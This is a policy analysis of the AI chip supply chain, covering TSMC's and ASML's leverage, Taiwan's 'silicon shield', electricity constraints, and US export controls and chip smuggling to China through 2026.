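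One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With compute measured in FLOP, σ was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other. With compute measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that one experiment at their scale became more expensive.

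The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year suggests a very different ratio, although the two figures may define research differently. An error in the assumed ratio would change σ only if the true ratio shifted over the decade, and the second result is more sensitive to such a shift.

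Cunningham and colleagues took another route and asked how much a better model would have to speed up research for progress to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(efficiency gained per unit of research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They set the first at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5, the slope from the capabilities index. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. To see how close companies are, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over a gain of 16 points, that is about 9% a point, short of the 15% needed. They think the engineers overestimated their productivity gains, but also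 that the effect of each point is growing.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, so the comparison of 15% with 9% is weak evidence for it. If we use Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year instead of 3×, the first number becomes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the required gain drops to roughly 7% a point. The engineers' 9% would then be enough. That doesn't show that acceleration has begun, because the 9% is probably too high and part of the tenfold gain comes from data that companies bought.

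Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds the same sensitivity with a different model. In this model, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, and each chip must get more done on the tasks AI has taken over. Without that efficiency gain, automating more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research staff at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, and any ratio above 1 is enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability because it only reflects how uncertain the inputs are. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

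Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their theory but have no figures for how strongly it limits research. The most direct evidence on that question is still Whitfill and Wu's two opposite results, so existing measurements don't support a confident claim in either direction.

A shortage of training compute could also stop the loop. If new methods help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, automated researchers with a fixed cluster would soon be inventing methods they couldn't use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such methods because they expected more chips each year, and that with a fixed supply they might look for methods that don't need larger runs.

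Even a successful loop would need chips to start, because automated researchers run on them. A company with ten times as many chips could start with ten times as many researchers. Companies that already own or rent large clusters would gain, and suppliers would lose leverage over them, because refusing to sell them new chips would no longer limit their progress.

### Electricity

Chips need electricity to run, and in some places it can be harder to get than the chips. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that six large American technology companies will use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 118 in 2024. That is only about 1% of world demand, but it strains the grid in regions where data centers are concentrated. The paper measures this strain by comparing data centers'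 demand with a region's generating capacity. At a level of 0.25, a grid may need new transmission lines or backup supply. Oregon is projected to pass that level in 2030 and Ireland to come close to 0.5, while Texas and Japan stay below 0.1.

The projection assumes companies expand their sites by 15% to 35% a year, and it doesn't test whether they would run out of power before chips. If demand grows faster than that, more regions will be in Ireland's position. Epoch AI expected electricity use by AI data centers to grow by about 60% a year.

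Local opposition also limits data center construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion, or about three gigawatts at $29 billion per gigawatt, fell through over three years. A developer who loses one site can often build at another. Epoch AI expected companies to spread large AI workloads over several data centers to ease the demand on any one grid.

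Worldwide, chips appeared to limit AI computing more than electricity did in 2026. TSMC's customers were competing for scarce wafers, which they had little reason to do if they expected the finished chips to sit idle for lack of power. Electricity could become the tighter limit, since a factory expansion can relieve a chip shortage while a data center's grid connection is still years away.

A shortage of electricity would make the most advanced chips more valuable. Epoch AI projected that installed computing power would grow 2.3× a year and electricity use 1.6×, which implies that each unit of electricity does about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. A data center owner who couldn't get more electricity could still do more computing by replacing old chips with new ones, but would have to buy them from the same few manufacturers. Utilities, grid operators and local councils would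 also gain influence, but there are thousands of them, and none could delay data centers worldwide the way ASML could delay chip factories.

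## What control of the leading factories gives Taiwan, TSMC and their rivals

A supplier holds a chokepoint if its customers have no substitute, a substitute would take years to build, and the supplier can refuse to sell to them. Market share is evidence only of the first condition. The ability to refuse matters just as much, because a monopolist that can't afford to lose a sale has little power over its customers.

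ASML passes the first two tests, since no other company has ever sold an EUV machine. The third is less clear, because governments hold most of the power to refuse its customers. ASML can refuse an order or move a customer down the queue, but the Dutch government decides which countries it may sell to. Refusing a customer for long would also lose ASML a large part of its income, because only a handful of companies make chips advanced enough to need EUV.

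TSMC's customers could switch to Samsung or Intel, which also manufacture at the leading edge, but switching is slow. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts on the company's July 2026 earnings call that a customer needs about five years to learn a new process, try it on test chips and prepare capacity with the manufacturer. A designer that already uses Samsung or Intel for some products could probably move faster, but even a much shorter delay would make an AI chip designer miss a generation or two of products.

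TSMC can refuse a customer more easily when several others want the same wafers, because it can sell them to someone else and lose almost no revenue. When a fab has spare capacity, TSMC loses the revenue from any customer it turns away. Even when demand is high, refusing all its customers would ruin it.

In ordinary times, none of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory is a chokepoint on its own, because customers can buy from the other two. In a shortage, the other two have little to spare, and new production lines take years to build. Antitrust law generally forbids the three from agreeing to cut off a customer. Memory is therefore a chokepoint against a whole country mainly when governments make all three companies refuse to sell to it, as the United States tried to do with China in December 2024.

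### Who gets the wafers

AMD and Nvidia compete to sell AI chips, and both depend on how TSMC divides its capacity. When Wei joked in December 2026 that he had no more wafers to share, his listeners included AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Mint reports that she joined him on stage a few minutes later and said she couldn't leave without asking for more.

Wei described in July how the company does this. TSMC asks its customers how many chips they will need, then asks the cloud companies that buy from those customers, and assumes that both groups are too optimistic. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he said. TSMC then checks on the data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. It also works with customers to balance the supply of wafers between AI processors and the ordinary processors that run beside them.

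TSMC makes chips for competing designers, so it knows their product plans several years ahead and can affect which of their products reach the market on time.

TSMC has less room to find extra wafers for AI than it used to. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones made up 22%. If wafers are divided in about the same proportions as revenue, moving every smartphone wafer to high-performance chips would increase their supply by only a third. TSMC has also been converting older production lines to newer processes. Packaging capacity, which had become easier to get in 2025, was in short supply again by July, and Wei said the shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

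TSMC has used this position cautiously. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. He also welcomed a competing packaging technology, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. By October, TSMC may have become less cautious. It had just reported quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion, up 41% from a year earlier, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

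Caution makes commercial sense for TSMC, because a customer it refuses has a reason to pay for an alternative. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Tesla has become the first major customer of Samsung's new fab in Texas, and that Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Pressure from the US government partly explains these deals, but a shortage at TSMC gives such projects a better chance of finding customers.

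The most ambitious attempt to avoid TSMC's queue is Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas for Tesla and SpaceX. Musk hopes to have a test chip by mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer. If Wei's estimate of five to seven years is right, a newcomer inventing its own process could not meet that schedule. Terafab may not have to invent its own, since Mint's *TSMC open to partnership with Elon Musk's Terafab* reports that Intel is helping to develop its technology.

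TSMC has discussed using the plant too, but Wei insists that TSMC run any fab it takes part in. Musk wants his own companies to run Terafab and has offered TSMC a sublease on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* suggests a compromise in which Musk owns the complex and TSMC operates its own lines inside it, but notes that this would be very awkward if Intel's process ran in the same building. TSMC and Musk had not announced an agreement by early December.

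Wei was flexible about who would own the plant but not about who would operate it. If Musk's staff ran TSMC's process, they would learn how it works, and TSMC would lose some of what makes it hard to replace. Musk can buy land and most of the machines, but he can't buy TSMC's experience in running the process unless TSMC agrees to sell it.

### Who controls the ground

A government can tax a chip factory, withhold its permits, forbid its exports or seize it, even though it can't tell TSMC how to make a better chip. Taiwan's government has used its authority to keep the best technology in Taiwan. Under its "N-2" rule, TSMC's foreign factories must stay at least two generations behind its domestic ones, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, an Indonesian repost of a CNBC report.

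The United States has power over TSMC because the company's largest customers are American and Taiwan relies on the United States for defense. In January 2026 the two governments agreed that American tariffs on most Taiwanese goods would fall from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Newsmax's *Taiwan Deal Fuels Semiconductor Growth in Ariz* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, saying that President Trump was the key to protecting Taiwan, "so they need to make him happy."

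Taiwan would pass the first two chokepoint tests against the United States, which can't replace Taiwan's fabs soon. It struggles with the third, as Lutnick's remark shows, because it could lose the protection it needs most if it refused American demands.

Much of the promised investment is in Arizona, but reports disagree about the amount. TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion there, and raised that to $65 billion by early 2025, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. At a groundbreaking ceremony that December, Wei announced "another 100 billion," which sounded like a new pledge. Trump and some news reports counted the money twice, with Trump putting the total at $365 billion, while other reports still gave $165 billion. TSMC then told AFP that the total was $265 billion, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). TSMC's page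 about the site gives the same figure.

Most of this is still only planned. The total covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Only the first fab was in volume production at the end of 2026. Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, saying the timing would depend on the market. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) puts U.S. construction costs at four to five times the usual level, well above the doubling that Tom's Hardware reported earlier.

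Lutnick says American fabs made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in the United States and will eventually make 40% and then 50%. Jacobs reports that even with all the projects under way, the country would have only about 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2030. The two figures are compatible because Lutnick's measures the share of American demand for the best chips, while Jacobs's covers worldwide capacity for all kinds. TSMC is developing 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, more than twice as many as abroad. The United States will have a useful backup supply, but Taiwan will remain the center of the industry for years.

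### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that the world's dependence on its fabs will prevent a Chinese invasion. This idea is known as the silicon shield. Former president Tsai Ing-wen popularized it in 2021, according to sofokleous10.gr's *Το μυστικό «όπλο» αξίας 10 τρισ. της Ταϊβάν* (2026), a Greek news report. The argument has three premises:

1. Stopping Taiwan's fabs would do enormous damage to China as well as to everyone else.
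2. A war would stop them, and China could not capture them in working order.
3. China's leaders care enough about the damage that it would change their decision.

Another version of the argument replaces the third premise with the claims that Americans would fight for Taiwan because they need its chips, and that China's leaders expect them to fight.

#### How much damage

The Greek report cites unnamed economists' estimate that an invasion of Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion, more than the war in Ukraine or the coronavirus pandemic. That figure is for an invasion, which would disrupt much more than the chip supply. Jacobs cites a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report that forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. At the current size of the American economy, that is more than $3 trillion a year. The association represents American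 chip companies, which were seeking subsidies for domestic fabs at the time, so the number may be too high. The loss still seems very likely to be large, because so many products need at least one chip from Taiwan.

A war over Taiwan would mainly slow the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers would add about 80 million more in 2027. If a war at the start of 2027 stopped all those sales, the world would finish the year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but existing clusters would keep running and users would keep most of the AI they already had. This is an upper bound on the loss, because some fabs outside Taiwan would also keep producing.

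China would suffer too. It buys almost half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to the Greek report. But American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips away from Chinese companies, so they have less to lose at the leading edge. China's own fabs would also keep working. After a war, China could therefore have a larger share of the world's new AI chips than before, even if it were much poorer.

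#### Why capturing a fab would not be enough

A leading-edge fab contains thousands of machines, made mostly by American, Dutch and Japanese companies. These companies also supply spare parts and software updates, and send technicians when something breaks. After an invasion of Taiwan, they would probably stop this support, and their governments would probably forbid them to continue it. The fab would also need a steady supply of very pure chemicals and blank wafers, many of which come from abroad.

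A captured factory would also need its engineers. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told CNBC that the company sends hundreds of engineers back and forth between its sites in Taiwan while it brings a new process into production. He was explaining why the newest technology would stay in Taiwan, but the same reliance on engineers would make the factories hard for an occupier to run. Soldiers can keep engineers in the building but would find it much harder to make them solve problems well. Some would flee, and others might quietly sabotage the work.

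Foreign customers would stop sending designs too, but China has chip designers of its own who would be glad of the capacity.

Nobody has tested any of this. An occupier might restart some older production lines, and captured machines and cooperative engineers could help China's own chip industry over several years. But the shield only requires the best fabs to stay out of action for a year or two, which seems very likely.

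#### Whether dependence deters an attack

The third premise is the weakest. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and leaders who would risk a war over territory might also accept an economic disaster. China has not invaded so far, but the US Navy and the difficulty of landing an army on a defended island could also explain that. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) opens by suggesting that a Dutch lithography machine may deter the next war over Taiwan better than aircraft carriers, but we can't tell which has been the deterrent just from the absence of a war.

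Dependence on Taiwan's chips could even invite an attack. If China's leaders came to see AI as decisive in their rivalry with the United States, they might want to stop the supply of chips to American data centers. They could do that without capturing a working fab, or even invading. Jacobs reports that American officials have warned technology executives that a blockade could cut off Taiwan's chip exports. China might be more willing to try a blockade than an invasion because a blockade would be easier to call off.

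Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the American version of the shield could endanger the United States itself. A country that can't do without Taiwan's chips has a stronger reason to enter a war with a nuclear power, even though the fabs might not survive the fighting. American leaders might choose to lose the chips rather than fight, and if Chinese leaders expected that, the shield would not deter them.

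Plants abroad should weaken the shield, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made half of its own advanced chips. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told The Wall Street Journal that the idea was "fracturing in multiple different ways." Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research company SemiAnalysis, told CNBC that the shield would hold until the end of the decade, because Arizona's plants will remain four to five years behind Taiwan's. Kundojjala's view fits the construction schedule better. Processors made in Arizona still have to be shipped to Asia for advanced packaging, so a war in the next year or two would interrupt much of that supply too.

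TSMC's Arizona fabs make Taiwan less safe if dependence on its chips deters a Chinese attack, as the silicon shield argument holds, but safer if that dependence invites attack, because they make Taiwan a less valuable target. Critics of the silicon shield sometimes argue both that dependence invites attack and that plants abroad make Taiwan less safe, but these objections conflict. Whether dependence deters or invites attack turns mainly on whether China's leaders fear losing Taiwan's chips more than they want to deny them to the United States, and outsiders have little direct evidence about that. If the shield is real but shrinking, China's leaders also have a reason to wait until it weakens.

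### Rare earths and Pax Silica

Even without acting against Taiwan, China has some leverage over the chip supply chain because it dominates the refining of rare earths. These metals are used in strong magnets, lasers and other precision parts, including parts of chipmaking machines. Observer cites a Reuters report from October 2026 that TSMC had started talking to equipment suppliers about machines with fewer rare-earth components, in case China restricted exports. The talks were at an early stage and TSMC declined to comment, but the discussions suggest that the company takes the risk seriously.

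Rare earths do fairly well on the three tests. Engineers can't easily find a substitute for a rare-earth magnet in a machine that has to position a wafer to within a few nanometers, and the Chinese government would lose little by refusing export licenses, because the quantities are small. Rare earths do worse on the time to rebuild, because other countries could develop a new supply within several years, as they could with gallium. A Chinese ban would also work slowly, because it would delay new machines and spare parts while existing fabs kept running until an important part broke.

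China's fabs depend on foreign machines too, so a long ban could hurt them, and American officials could respond with tighter controls on chips and tools. A trade truce has restrained both governments since October 2025. In *The chip war's next battleground*, Miller writes that the truce will expire in January 2027 because a summit in Shenzhen failed to extend it, and he expects supply chains to become the main area of conflict. He also writes that Nvidia ousted its chief executive, which later news reports contradict, so his claim about the truce needs confirmation.

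The US State Department started a group called Pax Silica in December 2025 to make this kind of pressure less effective. Its members cooperate on the whole supply chain, from refining minerals to building data centers. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed its declaration at the first summit. More than a dozen others have joined since, including India, Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

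If the members open enough mines and refineries, a Chinese refusal will matter less. Opening them will take years, and the money committed so far is modest. The United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment fund for energy and minerals, about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona.

Pax Silica could also help its members jointly refuse sales to China, but the declaration isn't binding, so each government decides for itself. The Netherlands joined as a partner without signing, and in 2026 Dutch officials and companies worried that further limits on sales to China would hurt ASML. Taiwan attends only as an observer, so it has no formal promise from the group to help keep its fabs running in a crisis.

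## Export controls as a test of the power to deny

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how ordinary trade can give one state power over another. Networks of payments, data and supply tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist payments after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

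On this account, a state needs a hub on its territory, laws that reach the hub, and officials able to enforce them. American controls on AI chips are a good test because the United States seems to have all of these. Its companies design most of the chips, and its export rules reach TSMC's factories because the factories depend on American technology. China, the target, has the money and engineers to look for ways around the controls.

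### Moving the line

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip limit covered only products that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800 instead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the limit to those chips by dropping the link-speed criterion.

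Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2023 limit for data-center chips was 4,800. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under it. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*. In August the White House announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from such sales, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

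The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control the supply of AI chips to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and also restricted exports of some model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

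The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit, and more memory. To get a license, the seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the units shipped to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government also collects a 25% tariff.

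Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government held back most of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters article published by Republic World as *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the stored chips would have increased their computing power by more than half. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

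### The rule of November 2026

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in another country. BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Three American law firms have published detailed guides to it: Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

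Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a developer based in China.

1. The company adds up the TPP that it would provide to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Here the total is 1,000 × 16,000 = 16 million. The limit is 12 million, or about 750 H100s.
2. Because the total is over the limit, the company needs an American license, even though the chips are already in its building and it may have had no part in exporting them.
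3. If it wants more chips, the seller must first obtain records of how it checks its customers and who owns them. If the company can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use.
4. If the company was already renting this much to Chinese customers before the rule took effect, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."
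5. Since it is in Malaysia, it needs a license for new AI chips whoever its customers are. The same now applies in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling.

The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS. In the five added countries, companies headquartered in the United States don't need the country license if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. They still need a license to rent to Chinese customers above the limit. Of the three guides, only Holland & Knight lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

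The limit, equivalent to 750 H100s, is low. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip is 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, the limit is 300 chips, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much as a small order without a license.

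The limit still applies when a job is split between sites that share work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected data centers. That could work for running a model that answers customers' questions, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company, so the data center has to know whom its customers are training models for.

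These duties give the American government information as well as a veto. Sellers must record who owns the customers of foreign data centers, and the monthly reports for the five countries list the product, the quantity and the users. Even if the government approved every license, it would learn a great deal about who was building what. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, and in the long run it may be as valuable to the United States as the refusals.

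#### The dispute over legal authority

The law behind the controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip doesn't obviously involve any of these, since the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only results. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to its user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and considers the agency's authority for parts of the rule unclear.

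BIS answers that changing a chip's use from a permitted one to a forbidden one counts as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the chip. Its claim is stronger for new sales than for chips that foreign companies already own, because governments have long attached conditions on use to exports. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licenses would give relief from.

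BIS also claims that an older rule required a license when a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data center's computing power. It invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deals contestable. If BIS is right, many companies broke the law while following what they took to be official advice.

In practice, a data center may obey without waiting for a court. The United States can't easily repossess chips in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let the owner buy the next generation, and a data center that can't replace its chips has poor prospects. WilmerHale also sees a sign that officials were split over whether to issue the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own rule.

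### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia. In 2024, American authorities began investigating whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of customers not to supply, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. According to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, the department also blacklisted Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and five companies connected to Megaspeed at the same time. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

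The chief executive of a large American chip designer resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had a relationship with a former executive of a data-centre company, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after the president had lobbied for him. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether the former executive was a spy. China calls the accusation groundless.

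Megaspeed's business seems to have been very large. Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) reports that Reuters examined 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The total includes amendments and overlapping deals, so it isn't a sum of completed sales. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a fuller account of the investigation, describes an Apex order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of almost $3.5 million per system suggests 72-chip racks. If so, and if each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the order came to about 79,000 H100e, roughly a hundred times the new limit.

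The Reuters documents don't show that any hardware reached China, or who used it in the end. If Apex's customers used it remotely from China, that may well have been legal. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* notes that Washington allowed this kind of remote rental for years.

There is better evidence that some other hardware did reach China. Bloomberg found a serial number in loan filings from a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The number matched a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, which have always been illegal to ship to China without an American license. The Straits Times carried the story as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which adds that such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and that Jensen Huang had once said the machines were too big to smuggle. On 3 December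 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

One rack has about 180 H100e of computing power, so the hardware that reporters have traced to Shanghai by serial number is a tiny part of a trade that American officials think is worth billions of dollars. A case in Singapore suggests how the rest could travel. Prosecutors there charged three companies in the Aperia group with fraud, alleging that their officers lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers (Mohan, 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*). A manufacturer that believes its customer's paperwork has little reason to investigate further, and it loses a sale if it does.

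Throughout this period, the United States controlled the hub and had the legal authority to restrict exports. Enforcement was weak because it relied on sellers to screen their own customers and on an agency that took about two years to blacklist a suspect.

### How much compute China gets

China obtains AI compute in four ways: licensed imports, smuggling, rental abroad and its own production. Licensed imports in 2026 were small compared with what American companies were buying. Even at $20,000 per H200, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would have bought only 120,000 of them. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in one quarter of that year.

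Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. They might have added only a third to what Chinese companies owned, or more than doubled it. Renting chips abroad may matter about as much. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A quarter would mean one rented chip abroad for every three in China.

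Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies also think this business is large. They expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year. The forecast also includes lost sales in the five added countries, some of them unrelated to China, but it suggests that the H20 and H200 sales politicians argued about in 2025 were a smaller channel to China than this business.

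#### Huawei and SMIC

China's own AI chips come mainly from Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, and SMIC, which manufactures it. By late September 2026 SMIC could process the equivalent of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month, up 10% in a year, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. This figure is a poor measure of China's capacity to make AI chips, because most of those wafers carry older kinds of chip.

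A better measure would be the number of working AI processors, which depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, and each pass can add defects. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors, raising the yield from 20% to 60% triples output from 12 working processors to 36, without any new machines. Huawei and SMIC don't publish their yields. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that yields were improving, but didn't give a number.

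Memory may be a tighter limit than yield. Many recent designs use eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory per processor. At that rate, the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped to China just before the December 2024 controls would equip fewer than 900,000 processors. To equip more, China needs to produce its own stacks or smuggle them in.

#### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which were about four months behind the frontier in 2026. This lag is surprisingly short if the controls work as their supporters hope. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no outside help should be about a year behind if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about two years behind if it improves threefold a year.

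Some of the difference could come from distillation, and some from American chips. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion about models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group. The patterns can't show whether the chips were in Shanghai or in a rented data center in Malaysia. But if the findings are right, the short lag is poor evidence of what Chinese companies could do with Chinese hardware.

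China may also have too few chips to run its models, however good the models are. It had more than 700 million generative AI users by mid-2026, according to an official Chinese estimate cited by Global Times, but only about a tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

### Whether the controls slow China or help it catch up

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt China comes from within China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's subsidiary put about $4.2 billion into prepayments for rented capacity, which suggests that Huawei's chips fall short in quality, supply or both. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck and that the gap with the best American models could persist for some time. The Chinese state controls the newspaper, so he had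 no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems there.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that refusing to sell chips to China was the right strategy. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he isn't neutral. Huang, who has even more at stake, argues the opposite. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes his argument that access to American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

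Huang is right that a ban on Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's. But his argument holds only if Chinese factories can meet that demand and China would have been willing to stay dependent on American chips if the United States had kept selling them.

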